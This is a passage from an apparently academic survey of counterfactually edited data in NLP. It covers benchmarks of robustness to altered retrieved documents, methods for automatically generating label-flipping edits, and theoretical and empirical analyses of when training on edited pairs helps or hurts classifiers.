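Research on retrieval uses the same term for this second ability. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and puts them in the model's prompt. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a benchmark called RGB, in which "counterfactual robustness" means recognising factual errors in retrieved documents after a warning that they may contain some. RGB and the reading tests score the same answers in nearly opposite ways:

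| Answer | Test of reading | RGB |
|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | correct | wrong |
| "Germany" | wrong | correct, but the error goes unreported |
| "The document is wrong. It was Germany." | wrong | correct, and the error is reported |

To build this part of RGB, the researchers had ChatGPT produce questions it could already answer, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. They checked the answers, retrieved documents about them and replaced the correct answers in those documents with false ones. They instructed the model being tested to say that the documents contained factual errors and to give the correct answer.

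ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with the altered documents. It reported an error in 7% or 8% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted, and corrected about 57% of the errors it detected. On the Chinese questions, its accuracy fell from 91% to 17%. The reading tests would count many of these wrong answers as correct.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the tension between relying on retrieved documents and relying on a model's memory. Developers add retrieval because a model may lack the relevant knowledge, so a system that always favoured its memory over the documents would defeat the purpose. If a document names a different prime minister from the one a model has stored, the document may be wrong or the model may be out of date, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Choosing well between them also requires evidence about the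 source, its date and how plausible the claim is.

Plausibility already had some influence on models in 2021. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name, which makes the passage absurd, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. They note that this may give some accidental protection against planted falsehoods. The same behaviour would be an error in a system meant to extract answers from the passage.

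The RGB figures are for models from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how well current models detect false documents. The results for reading are newer and show models following the supplied text in most cases. The models might still reject a false document if asked to, but neither *MemoReason* nor Zhong and colleagues tested this.

A system can avoid choosing between the two goals by giving two answers, one from the document and one from memory. A disagreement between them marks a claim for checking. *Understanding QA generation* (Azmary, Kayes and colleagues, 2026) tested models this way in Bangla with 6,303 altered passages. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was in meaning to the expected answer.

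When the prompt contained only a few worked examples, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.79 for its answers from the altered passages and 0.27 for its answers from memory. When the prompt also told it to reason step by step, the scores rose to 0.86 and 0.74. With only the worked examples, answers from memory scored just 0.35 even when the passages were unaltered, so conflict with the passage was not the main reason for the low score of 0.27. With step-by-step reasoning, altering the passages lowered the score for answers from memory from 0.81 to 0.74.

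## Producing counterfactual training examples

Edited examples can train a model as well as test it, but people write them slowly. At the 65 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid per revision, one edit for each of SNLI's 550,000 pairs would cost more than $350,000, before any checks. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work. Every method has to deal with four steps:

1. Choose which words to change.
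2. Write the change.
3. Assign a label to the edited text.
4. Filter out bad results.

A person revising a negative review to make it positive can see which words express the verdict and notice if the new version still sounds like a complaint. A program usually handles these steps separately, so an early mistake carries over into the later ones. If it changes words that don't determine the verdict, the review keeps its original verdict but receives the opposite label.

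### Replacing words with their opposites

Wang and Culotta automatically edited reviews by replacing decisive words with antonyms. They first trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight. On Kindle book reviews, "free" got a weight of −1.41, a strong sign of an unfavourable review, because it often occurred in sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". "Boring" also had a negative weight, so the weights alone can't show which of the two words expresses the reviewer's opinion.

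To identify causal words, the researchers looked for pairs of existing sentences that resembled an original and its edit. They removed a heavily weighted word from a sentence, then searched the sentences with the opposite label for the most similar remaining text. For example, "This was an amazing book" matches "This was a boring book" with a similarity of 0.977, where 1 means identical. They treated a word as causal if its best match scored above 0.95.

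The program replaces every causal word in a text with an antonym from a dictionary and assigns the opposite label. It accepts an antonym only if the classifier gives it a weight opposite in sign to the original word's, but it doesn't check the finished sentence. After the classifier was trained on both the original and edited texts, its weight for "free" shrank to −0.92.

The method found 32 causal words in the film reviews, and student annotators agreed with 27. But the annotators found 282 causal words in the full vocabulary, so the method missed most of them. Training on its edits raised the simple classifier's accuracy on the crowd workers' revised reviews from 61.5% to 74.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the original reviews from 81.6% to 74.2%. When the method used the annotators' 282 words instead of its own list, accuracy on the revised reviews reached 85.7%, close to the 86.9% from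 training on the crowd workers' own revisions. The method's choice of words was therefore a bigger weakness than its crude way of replacing them.

### Training a model to rewrite the decisive words

A trained generator can write whole phrases. Polyjuice, for example, is a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of original and edited sentences. A user picks a type of change, such as negation or insertion, and the model rewrites a sentence with that change. The edits don't target a particular label, so people have to label the results.

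Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, built a generator that aims for a chosen label and needs only an ordinary labelled dataset. It works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the dataset. In each example that it classifies correctly, mask the words that influence its output most.
2. Train T5, a model that fills gaps in text, to restore the masked words when given the remaining text and the correct label.
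3. Give T5 a different label and let it fill the gaps again.
4. Keep the new text only if the classifier from the first step predicts the requested label.

The influence of a word comes from the gradient *g*ᵢ, which measures how strongly the classifier's output for the correct label responds to small changes in the numbers that represent word *i*. The score is the word's share of the total:

*s*ᵢ = ‖*g*ᵢ‖ / Σⱼ ‖*g*ⱼ‖.

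If T5 only practised restoring words, it could learn to ignore the label, since the surrounding text often gives the answer away. Wen and colleagues therefore penalise it for restoring the original words when the label is wrong. Let *z* be the masked words, *c* the remaining text, *y* the correct label and *y*′ any other label. Training minimises

−Σ log *P*(*zₜ* | *z*₁, …, *zₜ*₋₁, *c*, *y*) − α Σ log(1 − *P*(*zₜ* | *z*₁, …, *zₜ*₋₁, *c*, *y*′)),

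where the sums run over the masked words, the second also runs over the wrong labels, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In one SNLI example, the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" entails the hypothesis "The men riding together". The system generated "The men riding horses" as a contradiction and "The men are professionals" as a neutral hypothesis. It can also rewrite the premise, for instance by changing the scene to men sitting in a crowded cafe.

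T5 had a flip rate of 24% on inference examples when it had no extra training and the gaps were placed at random. Training it on gaps chosen by the classifier raised the rate to 42%, and the penalty raised it to 69%. The words the classifier chose overlapped only moderately with those that annotators had marked as evidence (F1 score of 0.46).

Wen and colleagues then trained classifiers on 20,000 SNLI pairs or on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested them on data from other sources. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, adds reworded examples with unchanged labels.

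| Added to the training data | BERT, MNLI | Large RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, Yelp | Large RoBERTa, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 94.8 |
| Back-translated examples | 63.9 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 95.5 |
| AutoCAD edits | 69.7 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Crowd workers' edits | 66.3 | 81.9 | – | – |

Back-translation did little or nothing on MNLI, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gains there. On Yelp, however, back-translation gave the large RoBERTa almost the whole gain. AutoCAD's lead over the crowd workers' edits on MNLI may come from having more examples, since people had edited only part of the 20,000 pairs.

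### Giving up minimality for variety

Small edits meant to reverse a review's sentiment can leave it unchanged. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a review that says a version of *Wuthering Heights* is so watered down "that it's amazing they had the guts" to use the title. Wang and Culotta's program replaced "amazing" with "unimpressive" and labelled the result favourable, though it is still a complaint.

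Howard and colleagues keep what a sentence is about and let a language model rewrite the rest. Their program first extracts concepts such as "film" and "source material" with the help of ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. It then uses one of two versions of GPT-2, one trained only on favourable reviews and the other only on unfavourable ones. Given an opening *s*, it searches for the text *t* that maximises

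*p*(*t* | *s*) − λ Σⱼ (1 − *C*ⱼ(*t*)),

where *p* is the probability under the GPT-2 version for the opposite sentiment, *C*ⱼ(*t*) is 1 if the text contains concept *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a large penalty for leaving a concept out. The opening is either the first word of the original or its longest neutral beginning. With a neutral beginning, a game review that ended "I can't wait to buy it" became one whose writer can't recommend the game.

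The researchers added edits from different sources to the same 8,173 sentences from film reviews and trained RoBERTa on each mixture. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, averaged over 30 runs.

| Added edits | IMDb contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonym substitution | 89.7 | 77.1 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, first word | 89.0 | 78.0 | 95.0 | 92.3 |
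| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral beginning | 90.9 | 78.8 | 94.5 | 92.2 |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 95.2 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |

Antonym substitution helped on edited film reviews but hardly at all on text from other sources. The looser edits gained about two points on Amazon and less than one on Twitter and Yelp. Part of that gain may come from SST-2, a labelled dataset that the two GPT-2 generators were trained on and the antonym program didn't use.

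Some resemblance to the original still matters. When the program could write any text of the opposite sentiment, without having to keep any of the original's concepts, the classifier trained on its output did worse on every test set except ordinary IMDb reviews. Among the looser edits, training on those closer to their originals gave a score of 92.0% on Amazon, compared with 91.5% for those further away.

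The researchers inspected 50 edits with neutral beginnings, and only about half had really changed the sentiment. Edits of this kind made up 37% of the training sentences, so up to about 18% of the training set may have had the wrong label. In the same inspection, an even smaller share of the antonym edits had changed the sentiment. Bad labels may be one reason the gains were small.

### Changing the relation and keeping the entities

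A relation edit has to keep both entities, because replacing either one would change what the question is about. CovEReD instead replaces the entities and keeps the relation. Methods for finding influential words tend to select the entity names, which carry much of the information in a sentence. *Automatically Generating Counterfactuals for Relation Classification* (Zhang, Qian and Zhang, 2022) instead uses grammar to find the words around and between the entities. It replaces them with words from a training sentence that has a different relation, and uses that sentence's label for the new example.

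Part of the program replaces the connection between the two entities. A parser links related words in a graph, and the program finds the shortest path from one entity to the other. In "Wine is in the bottle" the relation is content-container, and in "Letter is from the city" it is entity-origin. If the words on the two paths are similar enough in meaning, the program replaces the first path with the second. This would give "Wine is from the bottle", labelled entity-origin.

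Another part replaces a word next to one of the entities. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with two sentences:

- "They drank wine produced by wineries" (product-producer)
- "They bought the grapes from farms" (entity-origin)

The program first looks for entities in similar grammatical positions. It scores each word's centrality, a measure of how well connected the word is in the graph. "Wine" scores 1.24, "grapes" 1.17 and "farms" 0.56, so "wine" pairs with "grapes". The verb attached to "grapes", "bought" (1.74), can replace either "drank" (1.17) or "produced" (1.24). The program replaces "produced" because its score is closer. The result is "They drank wine bought from wineries", with the label entity-origin. The program keeps the sentence only if a relation classifier trained on the original data predicts a different relation from the original.

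Adding these edits to the training data raised the F1 score on TACRED from 69.9% to 70.4% for a BERT-based extractor and from 65.1% to 66.2% for an older recurrent network. For an out-of-domain test, the researchers trained the extractors on news and tested them on broadcast conversations, telephone calls and weblogs from the ACE 2005 dataset. The recurrent network gained between 2.3 and 4.1 points, and the BERT-based extractor between 0.5 and 1.0.

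Even when an edit changes the predicted relation, the new label may be wrong. In one edit that the paper presents as a success, "lived in" replaces "from" in a sentence about teenage refugees from a violent home. The new label classifies the refugees as members of a collection, which fits poorly with people living in a house.

### Choosing a relation that fits the entities

Two given entities can plausibly have only some relations, whereas any review can be made favourable or unfavourable. *Generating Commonsense Counterfactuals for Stable Relation Extraction* (Miao, Li and Qian, 2023) gives the example "Eggs were moved into buckets", whose relation is entity-destination. A program that picks the new relation without regard to the nouns may write "eggs were caused by buckets". The paper's method picks a relation that similar nouns have elsewhere in the training data.

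The program first identifies which words to change. BERT proposes replacements for each word other than the entities, and a trained relation classifier labels each new version of the sentence. If a replacement changes the predicted relation, as replacing "into" with "from" might, the program marks the original word. A parser then adds the rest of the phrase, so the program treats "moved into" as one unit.

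To find a new relation, the program uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from specific to general. It compares the most specific categories first and moves to broader ones until it finds a relation other than the original. Another training sentence, for example, says that pizza dough was in a bin, which is a content-container relation. Dough is a foodstuff and a bin is a container, so the program records that a foodstuff and a container can have this relation. It can then assign the same relation to an egg and a bucket. GPT-2, trained to fill gaps for a given relation, then writes "eggs were contained in buckets".

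Miao and colleagues tested the method on SemEval, a dataset of relations between ordinary nouns, and on ACE 2005, where they trained on weblogs. The table gives F1 scores in percent for a BERT-based extractor.

| Test | No edits | Synonym replacement | AutoCAD | Graph-based edits | Commonsense edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, 1% of training data | 33.3 | 29.8 | – | – | 42.7 |
| SemEval, 3% | 59.3 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 |
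| SemEval, 10% | 76.5 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| SemEval, all | 88.1 | – | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Weblogs to broadcast conversations | 70.4 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| Weblogs to broadcast news | 70.6 | 72.8 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Weblogs to newswire | 69.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 70.7 |

The method helped most when training examples were scarce. It improved scores on text from other sources by 1.3 to 2.7 points, but synonym replacement, which leaves the relation unchanged, achieved most of the same improvement. The score rose from 53.3% to 70.5% on an adversarial test that the researchers built by editing SemEval's entities and decisive words.

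Human judges rated how well 100 edits agreed with common sense, on a scale from 0 to 2. The method's edits averaged 1.52, compared with 0.98 for the graph-based edits and 0.88 for AutoCAD's. An edit can agree with common sense and still be ungrammatical. For example, the paper counts as correct an edit that changed an orca "displayed in" an aquarium exhibit to an orca "to" an aquarium exhibit.

The constraint also has a drawback for extractors. If eggs and buckets appear only in plausible relations, a model can still narrow down the answer from the two nouns. It also isn't trained on sentences that state implausible relations, which an extractor has to report too.

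### Generation with large language models

With a single prompt, a large language model can choose which words to change, write the replacements and aim for a particular label. Early results for relations were poor. When Miao and colleagues had ChatGPT edit the ACE 2005 weblogs, training on the edited text lowered the score on broadcast conversations from 70.4% to 52.7%. On SemEval, ChatGPT's sentences scored higher on the writing checker Grammarly than those of the other methods, but in the printed examples ChatGPT produced a relation that wasn't on the list and reversed the direction of another.

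*DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to write many edits of inference pairs, then automatically removed those with obvious clues to the label, such as negation words or heavy overlap between premise and hypothesis. It then used DeBERTa, a strong inference classifier, to estimate the new label's probability before and after each edit, and kept only the edits that raised this probability by a large margin.

iFlip, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, gives the generator more than one try. A language model writes an edit, and a classifier checks whether its prediction has changed to the requested label. If it hasn't, the language model receives feedback and revises the text. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

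The table gives flip rates, in percent, for edits by the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, with BERT as the classifier.

| Procedure | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI premises | SNLI hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| Repeated attempts without feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Repeated attempts, random words named as important | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
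| Repeated attempts with a written critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from trying again and stopping at the first success. A list of random words helped about as much as a critique, so the generator seems to benefit from a prompt to try something different, whether or not the advice is good. Without early stopping, later revisions sometimes undid a successful edit.

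*CoBA* (2025) breaks a text into semantic triples, changes them, and rebuilds a text from the result. In a triple like (Facebook, acquired, Instagram), a program can replace the relation or an entity without finding the right words in a long sentence. Several classifiers vote on which words are decisive and which are spurious, and this worked better than asking a language model. When training included the rebuilt texts, two of the test scores in the paper rose from 52.3 to 87.2 and from 70.2 to 75.8. Rebuilding can reword a whole passage, so the results aren't minimal edits.

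### When the filter shares the shortcut

The methods differ most in where their labels come from and what checks them.

| Method | Chooses words by | Writes the change with | New label | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym substitution | matching sentences with opposite labels | a dictionary | opposite of the original | none |
| AutoCAD | influence on a classifier | T5 | the requested label | the same classifier |
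| NeuroCounterfactuals | keeping concepts and rewriting the rest | GPT-2 | opposite of the original | none |
| Graph-based edits | position in the sentence's graph | another training sentence | that sentence's relation | a classifier trained on the same data |
| Commonsense edits | effect on a relation classifier | GPT-2 | a relation found through WordNet | none |
| iFlip | the language model's choice, sometimes with hints | a language model | the requested label | the classifier it tries to flip |

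A classifier that relies on a spurious cue is unreliable for filtering edits meant to correct that reliance. Suppose a classifier predicts "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the generator has to contradict the premise about men on bicycles. If the generator writes "Nobody is wearing a suit", the correct label is "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention clothes. The classifier still accepts the sentence as a contradiction, so the filter keeps a mislabelled example that strengthens the shortcut. The classifier might also reject "The men riding horses", a real contradiction that lacks the cue and would weaken the shortcut.

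Let *v* be the share of generated edits that really have the requested label. If the filter accepts a share *a* of these and a share *b* of the others, the share of correct labels among the edits it keeps is

*va* / (*va* + (1 − *v*)*b*).

If 60% of the edited examples have correct labels, and the classifier accepts 90% of those and 10% of the mislabeled ones, then 93% of the remaining labels are correct. For edits that contain "nobody", the classifier might accept 99% of the correctly labeled examples and 80% of the mislabeled ones. If 60% of the labels were correct before filtering, only 65% would be correct afterward.

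*DISCO* reduces this risk by removing the best-known cues before passing the edits to its classifier, but a rule can only remove cues that somebody has already found. AutoCAD masks words only in examples that its classifier labels correctly, but the classifier may rely on a shortcut to do so. A weak classifier may also leave no usable edits to train on. With 1% of SemEval, AutoCAD and the graph-based method produced none, which is why the table of Miao and colleagues' results contains dashes. Their method has no final check, but it uses a classifier trained on the same data to choose which words to change.

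The training results for iFlip show that a flip rate is a poor measure of whether edits change the correct label. When OLMo 2 received the classifier's confidence as feedback, 82.6% of its hypothesis edits flipped the classifier's prediction. Training on these edits raised accuracy on the crowd workers' revised hypotheses only from 33.9% to 36.9% (guessing would give 33%), while training on the crowd workers' edits raised it to 57.0%. For premises, every kind of feedback led to lower accuracy than training without edits. The classifier was weak from the start, with 41% accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the gain from the human edits shows that it could learn. Many of the automatic edits probably flipped the prediction without changing the correct label.

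Results were better on film reviews. Training on edits guided by lists of influential words raised accuracy on revised reviews from 50.1% to about 90%, close to the 91.3% from human edits. Training on edits guided by confidence or a written critique raised it to only 71% to 72%, although nearly all of those edits also flipped the prediction.

### What a few human labels can fix

Human labels don't depend on the classifier's shortcuts. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how few human labels are enough. They used Polyjuice to generate 1,000 edits of SST-2 sentences, had people label 100 of them, and trained a second model to label the other 900.

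This labeller compares each edit with its original. If *f* is the classifier that needs correcting, *x* an original with label *y*, and *e*(*x*) the edit, the labeller *h* predicts

*y*′ = *h*(*x*, *e*(*x*), *y*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*e*(*x*))).

It can learn, for example, that adding "supposed to be" to "This movie is great" often reverses the label, even if *f* still responds to "great". It allows some edits to change the label and others to preserve it.

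The researchers also selected edits actively, favouring those from which the labeller could learn most. They made several predictions for each edit, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and computed

*H*(average prediction) − average *H*(prediction),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is large when the separate predictions are confident but disagree. The generator then wrote more edits of this kind.

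The table gives error rates, in percent, on reviews and posts from other sources.

| Labels for the other 900 edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Same as the original, except after negation | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| The classifier's own predictions | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Labeller | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Labeller with active selection | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |
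| Classifier trained on each source instead | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

Labelling edits with the classifier itself brought no gain, because when it misreads an edit, training on the wrong label reinforces the mistake. On edits that added a negation, the error rate was 4.5% after training on the 100 human-labelled edits alone, but rose to 13.0% when training also included 900 edits labelled by the classifier. With the labeller and active selection, the error rate was 2.2%.

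Human labels are cheap at this scale. At the 15 cents that Kaushik and colleagues paid per check, checking each of 100 edits once costs $15, and labeling all 1,000 would cost $150. Avoiding human labels saves a meaningful amount only for much larger collections. People can also disagree about the right label. In one example from the paper, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labeled positive and its negation negative, although neither sentence expresses an opinion.

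The labeller performed well on kinds of edit that were missing from its own training. When the researchers also removed a kind of edit from the classifier's training, the error rate on that kind was between 5% and 13%. The experiments also covered only tasks with two labels, where detecting a change is enough to determine the new label. For a relation, the labeller would also have to identify which of many relations the edited sentence states. TACRED has 42 labels, so 100 human labels would provide fewer than three examples of each on average.

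## What training on edited pairs changes and why it can fail

Researchers train models on edited pairs to remove the predictive value of spurious cues. If an edit changes only the words that decide the label, the remaining words appear once with the old label and once with the new one, so they no longer help a model predict the label.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) illustrates this with two short reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring", and one edit of each, "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". The table gives the number of favourable and unfavourable sentences that contain each word. The weight is the share of favourable sentences with the word minus the share of unfavourable ones.

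| Word | Originals: favourable / unfavourable | Weight | All four: favourable / unfavourable | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 / 0 | +1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| movie | 0 / 1 | −1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| good | 1 / 0 | +1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| boring | 0 / 1 | −1 | 0 / 1 | −0.5 |
| fascinating | 0 / 0 | 0 | 1 / 0 | +0.5 |
| not | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 | −0.5 |

In the originals, "book" has the same weight as "good". The edits reduce the weights of "book" and "movie" to zero, as intended. But "good" also loses its weight, because the edit to its sentence reversed the meaning by adding "not" and left "good" in place.

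A cue loses all its predictive value only if every original that contains it has an edit. Suppose that in a task with two labels, a share *p* of the examples with a cue have the label it suggests. If editors reverse a random share *s* of these examples and leave the cue in place, the share with the suggested label in the combined data is

(*p* + *s*(1 − *p*)) / (1 + *s*).

If *p* is 80%, editing every example lowers the share to 50%, but editing a tenth of them lowers it only to about 75%.

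Collecting more ordinary data doesn't remove the correlation. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model a biased writer who draws examples in which a word is equally common with both labels. Whenever the word appears with the unexpected label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. Among the finished examples with that word, the share with the expected label is 1/(2 − *r*). For *r* = 0.5, this is 67%, however large the dataset.

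Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the label in a language task, because meaning comes from combinations of words. A classifier should therefore give "good" no weight on its own, since "not good" is a complaint. But a classifier that only counts words can't represent such combinations, so it loses a useful signal when it ignores "good".

### Why the edited words matter

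Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain why classifiers rely on spurious cues and why edits help. A hidden factor *z* influences both the deciding feature *x*₁ and the cue *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label *y*:

*x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁, *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂, *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are independent random variation. A linear regression that receives the exact value of *x*₁ gives the cue a weight of zero. If it receives *x*₁ with a measurement error of variance *v*, the cue becomes useful, because it carries information about *z* and therefore about the true *x*₁. When *a*, *b*, *c* and the other variances all equal 1, the two weights are

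*w*₁ = 3/(3 + 2*v*) and *w*₂ = *v*/(3 + 2*v*).

The weights are 1 and 0 when there is no error, and 0.6 and 0.2 when *v* = 1. They approach 0 and 0.5 as the error grows. Text has no measurement error, but the researchers argue that a network's imperfect representation of it has a similar effect.

When an editor directly changes *x*₁, the edit breaks its link with the cue *z*. The cue is then unrelated to both *x*₁ and the label, so its weight is zero even if *x*₁ is measured badly. The same holds if the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. The editor then has to write the review that the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else the same.

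The researchers could test this account by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If the edited words are the deciding features, replacing them should make a classifier rely more on cues and reduce its accuracy most on text from other sources. Replacing the unedited words should do less harm there and might even help. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for classifiers trained on 1,700 IMDb reviews.

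| Classifier | Edited words replaced: IMDb | Edited words replaced: Yelp | Unedited words replaced: IMDb | Unedited words replaced: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier behaved as predicted. BERT didn't improve on Yelp when random words replaced the unedited words, but its performance fell less than half as much as when random words replaced the edited words. The amount of random text can't explain this difference, because reviews contain far more unedited words than edited ones.

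For natural language inference, replacing the words people had marked as evidence lowered BERT's accuracy on one part of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, which is close to guessing between the two labels used. Replacing the unmarked words lowered it only to 70.8%. This comparison is less fair because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of those pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones.

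The pattern did not appear when the words were chosen using attention or gradients, two automatic measures of how much a word influences a classifier, rather than by people. Automatic methods that choose words this way may therefore miss many of the words that determine the label.

### When an edit hides a useful feature

The loss of "good" in the table of word counts is an instance of a general problem. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, divide the features of a text into robust features *x*ᵣ, whose relation to the label stays the same in new data, and spurious features *x*ₛ, whose relation to it can change. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the features vary around the averages *y*μᵣ and *y*μₛ. An edit adds a vector to the example and reverses its label:

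([*x*ᵣ, *x*ₛ], *y*) → ([*x*ᵣ + *yz*ᵣ, *x*ₛ + *yz*ₛ], −*y*).

The ideal edit has *z*ᵣ = −2μᵣ and *z*ₛ = 0, so it moves the robust features from one label's average to the other's and leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, the spurious features have the same average under both labels, so a linear regression gives them no weight.

Now suppose there are two sets of robust features, *x*ᵣ₁ and *x*ᵣ₂, and the editor changes only *x*ᵣ₁. Then *x*ᵣ₂ also has the same average under both labels, so the regression can't distinguish it from a spurious cue and gives it no weight either, although it would have helped.

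The harm can exceed the benefit. Let the robust features and the cue be equally strong, with ‖μᵣ‖ = ‖μₛ‖ = 1 and unit variances, and let *m* = ‖μᵣ₁‖² be the edited share of the robust signal. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of a model that uses every robust feature and no cue, on data where the cue is unrelated to the label. Without edits the error is 1/6. With the incomplete edits it is

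(1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)),

which is larger than 1/6 whenever *m* is below 1/2. The paper gives the threshold as about 0.77, but its proof leaves out the correlation between *x*ᵣ₁ and *x*ᵣ₂ that arises because both depend on the label. Either way, editing too few of the robust features is worse than not editing at all.

In Joshi and He's example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. A word-counting model trained on this pair gives weight only to the verbs. It fails when "three children" replaces "two children", because "two" appeared with both labels in training.

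To look for this effect in real data, they sorted the crowd workers' SNLI revisions by kind of edit. They trained RoBERTa either on 700 original pairs plus an edited version of each, using only one kind of edit, or on 1,400 unedited pairs. They then tested it on every kind of edit. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over five samples of the data.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
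|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

Insertions fit the theory, since training on them helped with other insertions but lowered accuracy on four of the five other kinds of edit, by nine points for negation. Training on word or phrase replacements beat training on the unedited pairs on every test, including changes of number such as "two" to "three", which doesn't fit the theory. In the paper's main experiment, which used a single sample, the unedited pairs had beaten word replacements by three to six points on every other kind of edit, so the result for word replacements seems to depend on the sample. All the tests also consist of originals and crowd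 workers' revisions, so training on any revisions may help a model by teaching it the workers' habits.

The harm nearly disappeared when edited examples made up only a tenth of the 7,000 used for training. In that mix, no kind of edit lowered accuracy on any test by more than 1.5 points, probably because the model still learned from the ordinary examples about the features that the edits didn't change.

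### How edits can strengthen a bias

The decorrelation argument applies only to words editors leave in place. A word they add can become a stronger cue if they add it mostly to produce one label. For example, inserting "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise, so the edits can strengthen the link between negation and contradiction that SNLI already had.

Joshi and He found that contradictions made up 52% of the original examples with a negation word in the hypothesis and 66% of the revised ones. The share of entailments also rose, from 66% to 77%, among pairs where the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words.

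The stronger link between negation and contradiction made the trained models less accurate on examples with negation. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. RoBERTa scored 49.6% on this test after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, it scored 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively.

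One way to prevent this is to edit the part of the example without the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* takes hypotheses with known giveaway phrases and has a language model rewrite only the premise to fit another label. The phrase then occurs with two conflicting labels, and the edit can't add a "not" to the hypothesis. The method requires a list of the phrases beforehand.

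*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) deals with the same problem in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to write better ones. An edit meant to improve one quality of an answer can also change something irrelevant, such as its formatting. The method therefore adds pairs in which neither answer addresses the question and labels each pair a tie. Favouring bullet points does not make a reward model more accurate on these pairs.

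### Comparisons at equal size and cost

Training on edited pairs may help no more than training on ordinary data that would cost as much to collect. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 1,700 SNLI originals, on the same originals with their revisions (8,300 pairs in all), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested each model on MNLI. Adding the revisions to the originals helped, but no more than using the same number of ordinary pairs did.

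Minimal edits repeat most of the original text, so each one adds little variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals alone. On the test with "and false is not true", the model trained on the edited set did worse than both of the others, even though the originals alone had only a fifth as many pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that if editing takes workers as long as writing new pairs, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

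The 2019 inference results looked better largely because BERT's gains were on revised pairs, which workers wrote under the same instructions as the training revisions.

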